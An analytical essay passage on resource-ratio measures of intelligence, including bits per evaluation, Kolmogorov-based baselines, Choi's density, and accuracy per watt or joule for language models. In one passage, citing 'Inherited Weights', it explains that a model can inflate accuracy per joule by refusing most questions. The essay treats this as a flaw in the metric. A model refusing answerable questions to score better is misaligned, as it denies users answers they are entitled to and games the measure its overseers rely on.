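| 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 226 |
| 1,000,000 | about 95,500 |

With an overhead of 1,000 evaluations, the ratio for 226 draws is about four times the ratio for three draws. Once the overhead passes roughly 86,400, even a million draws rank above three. The ranking changes because three draws achieve so little relative to the large fixed overhead, not because guessing has become more effective.

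Biologists use the same equation to study how animals feed. An animal that feeds in separate patches gains nothing while traveling between them, and finds food more slowly the longer it stays in one. The marginal value theorem states that it should leave when its current rate of gain drops to its average rate, including travel time. Travel corresponds to F. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, proved that longer travel always lengthens the optimal stay, even when travel uses energy. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* applies the theorem to people, for whom F is the trip to the shop.

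The size with the highest ratio has little to do with skill. Calcagno and colleagues also proved that when all patches are alike, multiplying the gains by a constant leaves the best length of stay unchanged. (When patches differ, the animal should stay longer in one that becomes richer.) Similarly, if the overhead is 1,000, a searcher that gets twice as many bits from any number of draws still has its highest ratio at 226 draws.

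Some kinds of skill even reduce the number of draws that maximizes the ratio. Suppose a searcher knows enough to draw only from the best 1/1,024 of the candidates. This adds 10 bits, so n draws yield 10 + log₂ n bits. With the same overhead of 1,000, the ratio peaks at about 95 draws instead of 226, because the searcher has less need to search.

Overhead also affects real decisions about batch size. Jacobson and colleagues point out that generating one response at a time uses the fewest responses, since the system can stop as soon as it has a good one. But every new batch makes the user wait again, so this approach is far from the best once waiting time is counted. Their method therefore allows at most two batches. The delay is the reason for using larger batches, and it would apply regardless of the quality of the model's responses.

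Increasing returns at small scale have much the same effect as overhead. A chess program that searches only one move ahead may capture a pawn without detecting that it will lose its queen in reply, so searching a second move ahead can help more than searching the first. Suppose a system that uses n evaluations achieves a fraction n²/(n² + 100²) of its maximum performance. Its performance rises slowly at first, reaches half the maximum at 100 evaluations, and then levels off. Dividing by n gives a ratio proportional to n/(n² + 100²). The reciprocal of this expression is n + 10,000/n, which is smallest when the two terms are equal, so the ratio peaks at n = 100.

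If the system achieved ten times as much at every size, the peak would stay at 100. If it started more slowly, with 1,000² instead of 100², the peak would move to 1,000, even though the system would achieve less at every size.

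## Tiny programs and logic gates: achievement per bit of code

The resource in the denominator can also be description length, the number of bits needed to write down a system's program and stored data. This choice favors tiny systems even more strongly, although a searcher can no longer raise its ratio just by stopping early. A short program can get any number of bits of optimization per bit of code, while the thermostat gets only 1 bit per evaluation.

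### Ten million identical bits

In a comment to Yudkowsky, a reader named Toby showed how with two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, every bit must match its neighbors, so the only valid outputs are all zeros and all ones. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song.

If all strings are equally likely, the chance of succeeding at the first task is 2 in 2^10,000,000, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. A song scores lower because more strings qualify. Toby put the number of songs at millions of times the number of constant strings, which would lower the score by only twenty-odd bits. The true ratio must be much larger, because a listener won't notice small changes to a file, and a larger ratio lowers the song's score further.

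The next ratio divides achievement by description length. Suppose the program that prints zeros takes 100 bits and a program that composes songs takes 100 million (both figures are invented). The printer's ratio is about 100,000 and the composer's is at most 0.1, so by this measure the printer is at least a million times as intelligent. Its programmer can also raise the ratio at will. Changing the number of zeros from ten million to ten billion adds three digits to the program, or 24 bits at 8 bits per character, and raises the ratio to about 80 million.

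Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. A mind too dull to see the pattern might struggle over every bit, and another kind of mind might find it easy to sing MP3 files. If a solver could only submit random strings to a black-box tester, the first task would be the harder one, because fewer strings pass. (The reply refers to alternating bits, apparently a misreading, but exactly two strings alternate as well, so the count is the same.)

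This is right about blind guessing and explains what the 9,999,999 bits measure, but it depends on a very uninformative tester. Another commenter pointed out that if the tester graded each string from bad to good, the first task would be much easier than the song. Suppose the tester reports how many neighboring pairs of bits differ. Flipping every bit from some point onward changes only the pair at that point, so a solver can work along the string and keep each flip that lowers the count. That takes about ten million tests, against roughly 2^9,999,999 for blind guessing.

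The printing program doesn't guess, so its score reflects avoiding an astronomically long search that no sensible person would have attempted. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that what people find impressive has to be built out of optimization in a more complicated way, and that the printing program is trivial because it appears very early in a list of possible programs. That seems to me the right approach, but it requires replacing the ratio's numerator.

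No change to the denominator would help, as a short derivation from the definitions shows (it is not a published result). Let the printer achieve A bits using resources R, and let the composer achieve B bits using resources S. The printer achieves at least as much, so A ≥ B, and it uses less code, time, memory and energy, so R ≤ S. Take any positive charge f that never falls as resource use rises. Then

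A/f(R) ≥ B/f(S),

because the left side has a numerator at least as large and a denominator no larger. The charge could be the resource itself, its square root, its logarithm or a sum of several resources. Subtracting the charge instead of dividing by it gives the same ranking. Only a charge that fell as resource use rose could put the composer first, and it would reward waste.

### Giving simple outcomes more weight

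A commenter in the same discussion suggested a different baseline, the Solomonoff prior, which makes simple outcomes more probable than complicated ones. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) describes the idea as generating random programs instead of random outputs. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), coin tosses supply each bit of the program as the computer reads it. Ten million random bits have a 1 in 2^10,000,000 chance of all being zeros, but 100 coin tosses have a 1 in 2^100 chance of producing a given 100-bit program that prints those zeros.

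The probability of an output x is therefore a sum over all the programs that print it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the formula as

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the computer always knows when to stop asking for bits.

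With this baseline, a program run without input scores at most about its own length in bits. The derivation below is unpublished, but every step is standard.

1. Take a program of L bits that runs without input, prints x and stops. The chance that L coin tosses spell out this program is 2^(−L).
2. Other programs may also print x, and they can only add to its probability. So P(x) ≥ 2^(−L).
3. Optimization power depends on p, the total baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as x. That total includes x, so p ≥ P(x) ≥ 2^(−L).
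4. Therefore log₂(1/p) ≤ L.

Some sequences of tosses give programs that never stop, so the probabilities add up to less than 1. Scaling them to add up to 1 makes each one larger, which only tightens the bound. The word "about" is needed because the bound grows by the length of a translator if the program is not in the baseline computer's language. The choice of computer also matters, since one with a built-in command for a particular symphony would make that symphony look simple. The commenter therefore asked for a "simple" reference machine.

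The printer's score falls from 9,999,999 bits to at most 100, and its ratio falls to at most 1. Making it print ten billion zeros no longer helps, because the score can grow only as fast as the code.

The bound is also fairly tight when the target is one exact output. The length of the shortest program that prints x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). A string with many short programs is more probable than its shortest program alone would make it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a string with three programs of the shortest length and four that are one bit longer. Together they make the string five times as probable as a single shortest program would, which lowers its score by about 2.3 bits. The coding theorem bounds this factor by a constant, however long the string, so the score for an exact target is K(x) to within a constant.

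Most goals accept many outcomes, as the song task does. A set of acceptable outcomes could be probable as a whole even though every member needs a long program. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) studies when this can happen. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) explains that, by their theorem, a set can't be much more probable than its simplest member if the set is a typical example from some simple probability distribution. So for ordinary goals, the score is roughly the length of the shortest program that achieves them.

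The shortest program that does at least as well can be much shorter than the program someone actually uses. Suppose a 50,000-bit program can write a pleasant jingle and encode it as an MP3 file. If the goal ranks all pleasant songs equally, the 100-million-bit composer scores at most 50,000 bits, however beautiful its songs. This still beats the printer's 100 bits, so the new baseline fixes the problem with the numerator. But dividing by description length gives the composer a ratio of at most 0.0005, while the printer's can be close to 1. The tiny program's advantage is no longer unlimited, but it is still about 2,000-fold.

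The repaired ratio mostly measures how concise a program is. A program that prints an exact target scores roughly K(x)/L, so the shortest program for a given target scores best, whether the target is a string of zeros or an encyclopedia. No general method can calculate K(x). In Plus Magazine's *Information is complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that such a method would let a very small program find a string whose complexity was much greater than the program's length. But that program would produce the string, so the string's complexity couldn't exceed the program's length. An upper limit is easier to get, because K(x) can't exceed the length of any program that prints x.

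### Programs that read input

The bound doesn't cover a thermostat, because a thermostat acts on temperature readings. A record of 10,000 correct decisions may look very complicated under a baseline that ignores those readings, even though the rule behind it is simple. Letting the random programs read the same input fixes this. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* defines this conditional baseline, which counts the programs that print x when given y. The same four steps then apply. If the thermostat's rule takes 50 bits (an invented figure), its 10,000 bits shrink to at most 50.

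For this to work, the baseline must draw one program for the whole run. If it drew a new program for every decision, the thermostat could score about one bit each time and its total would return to 10,000 bits. Yudkowsky noticed the same choice in how people judge machines. They give all of a program's solutions together no more credit than they give the work of writing it, so Deep Blue counted as a one-time effort for its programmers, even though the machine had to work out every game separately.

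*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, also measures intelligence against a baseline. The baseline is a mixture of policies, or rules for choosing actions, preferably with more weight on simpler policies.

Such a baseline gives a program's output no more credit than the length of its code, however much computation the program performs. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that simulates evolution with 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program. The essay then describes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, where a civilization spreads between galaxies and spends trillions of years on science. Mathematically, the whole civilization contains 400 bits of complexity. Yudkowsky thought it would still deserve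 to count as a great power, but anything it printed would get at most about 400 bits of credit under the new baseline. Counting running time as well as code length, as Levin complexity does, would give some credit for the computation.

### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, keeps description length in the denominator but replaces optimization with variety. The intelligence density of a system S is

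I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

C(S) is the system's total description length, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce from different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other. A rock scores about zero because its responses are almost entirely predictable from one another.

The definition doesn't require correct outputs. Choi treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain, so a system that gives varied but wrong answers can have a high density. Yudkowsky's ratio, by contrast, doesn't increase with variety that serves no goal.

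The logic gate XOR reports whether two input bits differ. Choi gives it a description length of about 4 bits and two independent outputs, 0 and 1, so its density is log₂ 2 divided by 4, or 0.25. The table compares XOR with other systems. The values in the last three rows come from applying Choi's formula to description lengths from the paper.

| System | Description length | Density |
| --- | --- | --- |
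| XOR gate | 4 bits | 0.25 |
| n-bit adder circuit | proportional to n | constant |
| Single-digit multiplication table | 700 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 × 100 multiplication table | 70,000 bits | 0.00019 |
| Multiplication routine, 10-digit numbers | 800 bits | 0.083 |
| Multiplication routine, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 bits | 8.3 |
| Human brain, multiplying 10-digit numbers | 10¹⁴ bits | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

(Choi prints 0.00005 for the larger multiplication table, but dividing log₂ 10,000 by 70,000 gives 0.00019.)

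An adder circuit that handles numbers twice as long needs about twice as many gates. The logarithm of the number of cases it covers also doubles, so its density stays constant. A lookup table does worse because its length grows with the number of entries, while the numerator grows only with the logarithm of that number. Choi calculates that a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need about 10⁴⁰³ bits and have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The formula therefore gives the giant lookup table a very low density, as it should, without anyone having to decide whether the table is intelligent.

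The measure handles brains badly, giving the XOR gate hundreds of billions of times the density of a brain multiplying 10-digit numbers. Even the multiplication routine matches the gate only once the numbers reach about 30 digits. Choi acknowledges that general-purpose systems have low density and treats this as a consequence of their breadth, not a defect. Memorizing the multiplication table also lowers a child's density, even though the child answers faster, because the table adds to description length without adding any product that the child couldn't already work out by repeated addition.

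### Judging by growth

Choi's remedy is to look at how density changes as the domain size n grows, instead of at its value. For multiplication, n could be the number of digits in the numbers to be multiplied. A system *knows* the domain if its number of independent outputs grows without limit while its description length stays fixed. Its density then also grows without limit.

The multiplication routine passes because its density grows with the length of the numbers. It consists of a single-digit table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6n/800. (Choi counts pairs of inputs, although different pairs can have the same product, as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 do. Counting distinct products would give a lower density, but it would still grow.) The adder circuit and the lookup table fail because both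 must get bigger to handle longer numbers, and the XOR gate fails because its domain is fixed.

Unlike the ratio, this criterion distinguishes systems that generalize, by applying one rule to cases nobody stored in them, from systems that need more hardware for each new case. A program with a million unnecessary lines still passes if it works for numbers of any length.

It no longer ranks the short routine above a brain, since both can multiply, but it doesn't rank the brain higher either. Comparing densities among the systems that pass would put the routine first again, because a brain's description is 125 billion times as long, so its density at multiplication is lower by that factor for every n. To match the gate's 0.25, a person would have to multiply numbers nearly four trillion digits long. Reading one of them at one digit per second would take about 120,000 years.

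Adding up domains helps the brain only a little. Choi notes that the logarithms of the output counts add when domains are independent. If each domain contributed as much as multiplication does, a brain would need to handle about 125 billion of them to equal the routine's density. Counting the domains each system handles would instead put the brain far ahead, but someone would have to decide whether addition and subtraction are one domain or two.

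Some trivial programs also pass. A program that copies its input one digit at a time has 10ⁿ possible outputs for n-digit inputs, and copies of unrelated numbers are independent. If the program is 20 bits long, its density is about 3.3n/20, roughly 20 times that of the multiplication routine, and grows without limit as n increases. Under the conditional baseline, the program would score at most 20 bits, because that baseline does not count information that arrives in the input.

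Even the XOR gate can pass if someone uses it repeatedly. Given n pairs of bits in sequence, it can produce 2ⁿ different strings. Choi counts whatever drives the repetition as part of the system, but a loop adds only a fixed number of bits. Repetition also works for addition, since a one-digit adder that stores its carry can add numbers of any length. Whether a gate counts as knowing its domain or merely computing therefore depends on whether the observer considers a single use or a long series.

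Choi discusses another awkward case, a source of true randomness, whose outputs are independent and unlimited. (A pseudo-random generator fails because each output determines the next.) Choi concedes that the random source technically passes and says that correctness must be used to judge whether the variety is aimed at anything. That answer is reasonable, but it brings back the standard of success that the density formula left out.

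The criterion is harder to apply to finite domains, because they can't grow. To class chess engines as knowing chess, Choi imagines boards with more and more squares. An engine written only for the ordinary 64-square board can't play on larger ones, so its domain is as fixed as the XOR gate's. A weak program that accepted boards of any size would meet the criterion even though this engine would not.

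Choi replies that the infinite limit is an idealization, and that in practice a tester need only choose a case too large for the system to have memorized. This works for conversation, where a complete table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, but not for tic-tac-toe, which has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions. A table of the best moves and a program that computes them would play identically, and there is no larger case that could distinguish them. They can be compared only by description length, which favors the shorter one.

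## Intelligence per watt: the ratio applied to language models

Engineers now calculate a resource ratio for real AI systems, with electricity as the resource. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025, since revised), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues divided the accuracy of language models by the power they draw. They wanted to know how much of data centers' work could move to people's own machines. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), the Stanford laboratory's announcement, compares this to the move from mainframes to personal computers. PCs only had to become efficient enough to meet people's needs, not outperform mainframes.

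The study covers more than 20 models, eight kinds of chip and about a million queries. Nearly half of the queries are real chat prompts, nearly half are reasoning questions, and the rest come from multiple-choice exams. On questions with a known answer, accuracy is the share a model gets right. In chat, a reply counts as correct if another language model judges it at least as good as a much larger model's reply. The two main formulas are

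accuracy per watt = average accuracy / average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy / average energy per query.

A watt is one joule per second, so the energy for a query is the power multiplied by the time the answer takes.

Accuracy is a cruder measure of achievement than optimization power because it counts every correct answer as 1, however unlikely a random guess is to be right. Picking the right one of ten options takes about 3.3 bits of optimization power, and finding the right integer from 0 to 999 takes about 10.

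The authors took the best model of each year that could run locally and paired it with a leading chip of the time.

| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 7.92 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 × 10⁻³ |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 × 10⁻³ |

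The ratio rose 5.3-fold in two years, and the authors attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Dividing each accuracy by its ratio gives the power, which fell from about 293 watts to 171. The factor of 3.1 is therefore the rise in accuracy, and 1.7 is the fall in power. The split is rough because some of the power saving comes from the model. The published figures for Qwen3, another family of models, imply about 353 watts on the same Apple chip.

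### Power, energy and time

The ratio sometimes favors larger models. GPT-OSS-120B did well with about 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, though it uses fewer than 20 billion of them at each step. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models also scored higher per watt. On the Apple chip, the ratio rose from 1.40 × 10⁻³ for the 4-billion-parameter model to 1.97 × 10⁻³ for the 32-billion-parameter model.

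This is because power hardly varies with model size. All four Qwen3 sizes work out at about 353 watts on the Apple chip and about 253 on Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip, so dividing by power leaves the models in order of accuracy. The larger model takes longer to produce each answer, but accuracy per watt leaves out time. Accuracy per joule includes it, and on the B200 the order reverses. The 8-billion-parameter model gets 8.71 × 10⁻⁵ and the 32-billion one gets 5.91 × 10⁻⁵, though the larger model's accuracy is 12 percentage points higher.

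For a single query, the two formulas differ by a factor of time:

accuracy per watt = accuracy per joule × seconds per query.

At a given accuracy and energy, then, a slower system scores higher per watt, because power is measured per unit of time and accuracy is not. Data-center operators avoid this problem by measuring throughput per watt. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) explains that throughput is work divided by time and power is energy divided by time, so the time cancels and leaves work per unit of energy.

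*What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) reports measurements from a small video-processing computer. A power-saving mode cut average power by 29.8% but made the run 51.7% longer, so total energy rose by 6.55%. If accuracy stayed the same, accuracy per watt would rise by 42% while accuracy per joule fell by 6%.

Measuring per watt or per joule can change which hardware looks better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M2.5, on multi-step computer tasks. An Apple machine scored 3.7 times as high per watt as a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, but the server scored 3.0 times as high per joule as the Apple machine.

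### The phone and the data center

The same study tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compressed to 4-bit numbers, on an iPhone 16 Pro, whose chip draws at most about 12 watts. The model answered 38.0% of queries correctly while the phone drew 9.5 watts. The same compressed model got 44.5% on each of two workstation chips, the Apple M4 Max at 240 watts and the Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada at 220.

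The authors give the phone 13.3 × 10⁻³ per watt, about seven times the workstation figures. By their own formula its lead should be larger, because 38.0% divided by 9.5 watts is 40 × 10⁻³, about 20 times the workstation figures. (All five of the phone's published per-watt figures are about a third of what the formula gives. Its per-joule figures agree with the formula.)

Whichever figure is right, the phone leads per watt even though its answers are less accurate and take ten times as long as the Apple workstation's (36.8 seconds against 3.5). Its lead is smaller per joule, at about 2 times the Apple chip's figure and 1.3 times the Nvidia chip's. Of the five configurations on the phone, the least accurate had the highest accuracy per joule. This was a small Granite model that scored 28.5%. Its accuracy per joule was three times that of the most accurate configuration, which scored 42.5%,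 but its margin over the compressed Qwen3 model was within the measurement error.

Batching has the opposite effect. A data-center chip can answer many queries together, reading the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. The queries share the energy used for that read, which is a fixed overhead much like a random guesser's. The study measured this effect on the B200.

| Model | Accuracy per joule, one query at a time | Accuracy per joule, 64 at a time | Gain |
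| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.92 × 10⁻⁵ | 104.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.8× |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.22 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.2× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 132.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.7× |

GPT-OSS-120B goes from last to first, although the authors describe rankings as stable across batch sizes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found a similar effect on a server with eight H100 chips. Handling one request at a time took 6.6 times as much energy per token (a word or piece of a word) on average, because the rate of output fell 11-fold while power fell only 1.5-fold.

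So accuracy per joule can favor a large system over a smaller one, because many users can share the large system's overhead, while a phone has only one user. This gain doesn't reflect greater ability, since the model gives the same answers with or without batching. Batching may even lower accuracy per watt. The chip's power rises from 255 watts to 883 with 64 queries, so if the formula divides each query's accuracy by the whole chip's power, the ratio falls by about 70%.

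### A blind guesser under 24 watts

Accuracy can't exceed 1, but power can vary without limit, so when systems differ greatly in size, their ranking depends mostly on power. A model with perfect accuracy that drew as much power as GPT-OSS-120B would score only 1.4 times as high as GPT-OSS-120B, while a device that matched its accuracy on a thousandth of the power would score a thousand times as high.

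The calculations in the rest of this subsection are illustrations, not published results. MMLU-Pro, one of the exams in the study, gives ten options for each question, so a blind guesser gets about 10% right. Its accuracy per watt beats GPT-OSS-120B's if

0.1/P > 4.18 × 10⁻³,

which holds whenever its power P is below about 24 watts. A microcontroller that drew a tenth of a watt would score 1, about 240 times GPT-OSS-120B's figure, and a flawless model could match it only by running on a single watt. (The comparison flatters the guesser a little, because the 4.18 × 10⁻³ also covers chat and open-ended questions, where picking an option at random isn't possible.)

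The gap is wider when measured in accuracy per joule. If the microcontroller takes a millisecond per guess, it uses 0.0001 joules and scores 1,000, nearly 900,000 times the best figure on the phone. Diminishing returns already bias the ratio toward small systems, and the bias is stronger here because guessing gets 10% accuracy for almost no energy, so the accuracy curve starts above zero.

Subtracting the 10% expected from chance would reduce the guesser's score to zero, but a program only slightly better than chance would still beat the language models. A program that always picks the most common answer letter might get 11%, which leaves one percentage point after the subtraction. At a tenth of a watt, it would score 0.1, about 24 times GPT-OSS-120B's published figure. Using questions with answers that are harder to guess helps more. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole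 numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guesser is right once in a thousand tries and has to draw less than 0.24 watts to beat GPT-OSS-120B's figure, which the microcontroller still does.

### Coverage and routing

No model that merely guesses tops the published tables, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues picked each year's leader for its accuracy and then calculated its ratio. They also report coverage, the share of queries answered correctly, so readers can see how often a low-power model fails. Coverage averages 49.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. For the local models, it also varies by subject, from over 93% in creative fields to 60% in architecture and engineering.

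Their headline coverage figure of 88.7% is a best-of-N result, because it counts a query as covered if any one of the 20-odd local models gets it right. If 20 people guessed independently and at random on a ten-option question, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The local models are far better than guessers, and the authors acknowledge the selection effect when they explain how the local models jointly beat three leading commercial ones on some tests. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 20 replies to trust.

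The study's routing simulation, which covers 80.2 million queries over a day, comes closer to real use. A router sends each query to one of four small models on an Apple chip or to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model in a data center. A perfect router would send the small models the 80.7% of queries they can handle and use 80.4% less energy than sending everything to the large model. A router that routes 80% of queries correctly would use 64.3% less energy. The simulation assumes that misrouted queries fall back to the large model, but a real router that sent a hard query to a small model might return a wrong answer.

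Routing avoids favoring trivially small systems because it compares the energy needed for answers of roughly the same quality. Dividing by resources works under that condition. A blind guesser has a very high ratio, but a sensible router would not send it any queries because its answers are too poor.

### Perrier's bound

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) inverts the ratio, dividing power by intelligence, and asks how low physics allows the result to go. Perrier starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least c joules of heat, where c is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ at room temperature.

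1. In a time τ, a system performs N irreversible operations, such as erasing or overwriting memory. Real hardware wastes energy, so the total is E = F·N·c, where F is an overhead factor.
2. Power is E/τ. If I is the system's intelligence, its watts per intelligence are F·N·c/(τ·I).
3. Assume that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, so that I ≤ α·N for some constant α.
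4. Putting α·N in place of I can only make the fraction smaller, so

watts per intelligence ≥ c·F/(α·τ).

N has canceled out, so a pocket calculator and a data center with equal F, α and τ have the same limit. This apparent neutrality about size comes entirely from step 3. Perrier justifies that step by arguing that planning involves merging possible futures and overwriting memories, which a system can't undo without using energy. That is a reason to think intelligence needs irreversible operations, but not that a million times as many operations can produce a million times as much intelligence.

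In fact, Perrier's own measure of intelligence rules this out for large systems. It is a weighted sum of scores on a fixed list of tasks, and each score lies between 0 and 1, so intelligence can't exceed the total weight, W. A system that has reached W gains nothing from further operations, and its watts per intelligence are at least c·F·N/(τ·W), which grows in proportion to N. Suppose W is 1 and α is 0.001. The cap then takes at least 1,000 operations to reach, and a system that performs a million can't get within a factor of 1,000 of Perrier's limit. Similarly, if intelligence grew only with log₂ N, as in brute-force search, the lowest possible figure would grow with N/log₂ N. (These extensions are derivations from Perrier's definitions, not Perrier's results.)

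The theorem is still true, but a large system may be unable to come near the theorem's limit. Perrier says that it is unclear how general the link between irreversibility and intelligence is, and that specialized systems can achieve better ratios by giving up flexibility. The limit falls as τ rises, so taking longer helps here too.

*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) compares systems more carefully. It defines a speed-up only between systems with equal intelligence scores, as the number of irreversible operations one needs divided by the number the other needs. A blind guesser therefore has no defined speed-up over GPT-OSS-120B, because their scores differ. To count as an "algorithmic catalyst," a system must also keep its advantage as the set of problems grows without limit. This excludes lookup tables, which save work only on the answers they store.

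The sequel also counts the energy used in training, which accuracy per joule leaves out. In an invented example, training uses a million joules and saves 100 joules per query, so the system must answer 10,000 queries before the savings equal the energy used in training. For a model of search in which each extra bit of program doubles the work, Perrier proves that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the information the system holds about the class of problems, plus a constant. Each further doubling of speed therefore needs about one more bit of relevant knowledge, and adding that knowledge takes energy unless the training data already supply it.

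### Attempts to improve on the ratio

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) applies accuracy per joule to models that reason at length before answering. It uses published AIME results for a small Qwen3 model at several limits on reasoning length, and estimates the energy with a formula whose average error is about 12%.

| Tokens generated | Accuracy | Estimated energy | Percentage points per kilojoule |
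| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 46.8 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33.1 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 25.8 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 20.3 |

Energy grows faster than the number of tokens, because the chip rereads a stored record of all earlier tokens to produce each new one. The ratio peaks at 14% accuracy, so anyone who used it to set the limit would stop the model there. If accuracy kept growing at the peak rate, it would reach an impossible 106% at 2,265 joules. For a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ratio peaks at 15% accuracy, although the model can reach 44%. Its ratio at 28% is almost as high, so a small change in the energy estimates could move that peak.

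A system can also raise its ratio by refusing to answer questions. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues for accuracy per joule where energy is scarce, but only alongside coverage (the share of questions answered) and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Suppose a model spends 100 joules on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, for an accuracy per joule of 0.007. If it instead refuses 90 of them at 1 joule each and gets the other 10 right, its accuracy on answered questions is 100% and its ratio is about 13 times as high. Even if refusals count as wrong answers, 10% accuracy at an average of 10.9 joules gives a slightly higher ratio than before, 0.009 per joule. Reporting coverage shows readers that the model refused most questions, but refusing still raises the ratio.

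Yang and Armour reject the ratio because it "can favour inexpensive configurations with poor absolute capability". They measured 86 models on seven benchmarks and used Pareto comparison, which keeps score and energy separate. Only 21 of the 82 configurations in their main comparison are on a frontier, meaning that no rival improves on their score or energy use without doing worse on the other. The other 61 typically use 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scores at least as well. Their data include clear waste that is visible without a ratio, as when one configuration uses 1,307 watt-hours to score 77.6 and another uses 49 watt-hours to score 79.5.

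Their results also show that the ratio doesn't always favor weak systems. The energy per correct answer on AIME, the inverse of accuracy per joule, ranges from 0.54 to 815 watt-hours, and the highest figures come from models that get almost nothing right. Low energy use helps a model only if it gets some answers right. That condition is easy to meet on easier tests, or when guessing uses little enough energy. A blind guesser could be on the Pareto frontier as long as no system using less energy was at least as accurate, but Pareto comparison wouldn't rank it above a more accurate model.

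A frontier leaves many pairs of models unranked. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, objects that a frontier reveals little about the models that are not on it. *Smart but Costly?* (2025) instead gives each model a single score, its accuracy divided by the accuracy expected at its level of energy efficiency. Models that use less energy are therefore held to a lower standard, and their ratings depend on how much lower it is.

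## Minimum thresholds: energy benchmarks and tests of skill

The simplest fix is to score efficiency only for systems that reach a minimum threshold of achievement. Yudkowsky's wooden-wagon test suggests such a threshold. Designers of computing benchmarks have used thresholds for years, for much the same reason.

### What a threshold does to random guessing

The figures in this subsection come from the definitions, not from published results. Suppose a searcher must reach t bits of optimization power to qualify. Since n random draws yield about log₂ n bits, it needs at least about 2^t draws. The ratio of bits to draws falls from three draws upward, so the smallest qualifying searcher has the highest ratio, t/2^t.

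| Threshold | Draws used by the winner | Bits per draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.156 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.0098 |
| 20 bits | about a million | 0.00002 |
| 30 bits | about a billion | 0.00000003 |

With a minimum threshold, the ratio still favors the smallest system that qualifies, and each extra bit in the threshold doubles that system's size. Anyone who thinks 1,024 guesses should rank above a million needs a reason to set the threshold at 10 bits instead of 20, and the ratio doesn't provide one.

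Exceeding the threshold counts for very little. With a million draws, the skilled searcher that gets twice a blind one's bits has about 40, but at a 10-bit threshold its ratio of bits to draws is about 245 times lower than that of 1,024 blind guesses. With only 32 draws, the skilled searcher would get exactly 10 bits and win easily. A threshold therefore identifies skill, provided that each system can shrink until it only just passes. Division then works well because it compares how little each system needs to do the same job.

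The threshold also has to apply to reliable performance rather than a lucky run. A single blind guess reaches 10 bits once in 1,024 tries, and because it used only one draw, its ratio on that try is very high. Even averaged over all its tries, with failures counted as zero, it scores about 0.011 bits per draw. A searcher with 1,024 draws reaches 10 bits only 63% of the time and averages about 0.007, so the single guess would score higher. Requiring success 99% of the time rules out the single guess, and the winning searcher then needs about 4,700 draws.

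The minimum threshold has to be a task, such as winning a game of chess, because a threshold in total bits would not exclude the thermostat. After 10,000 decisions the thermostat has 10,000 bits, so it meets any threshold that the chess engine meets with 205 bits.

### JouleSort: fixing the amount of work

Rivoire, Shah and colleagues (2007), in *JouleSort*, wanted a benchmark to compare the energy efficiency of computers ranging from handhelds to clusters. They chose sorting because every kind of computer does it and it exercises the processor, memory and disks together. They rejected average power as the measure of resource use because a machine that drew almost no power would score well however long it took to finish. Accuracy per watt has the same weakness. Their first proposal gave each machine a fixed time, such as a minute, and ranked the machines by records sorted per joule.

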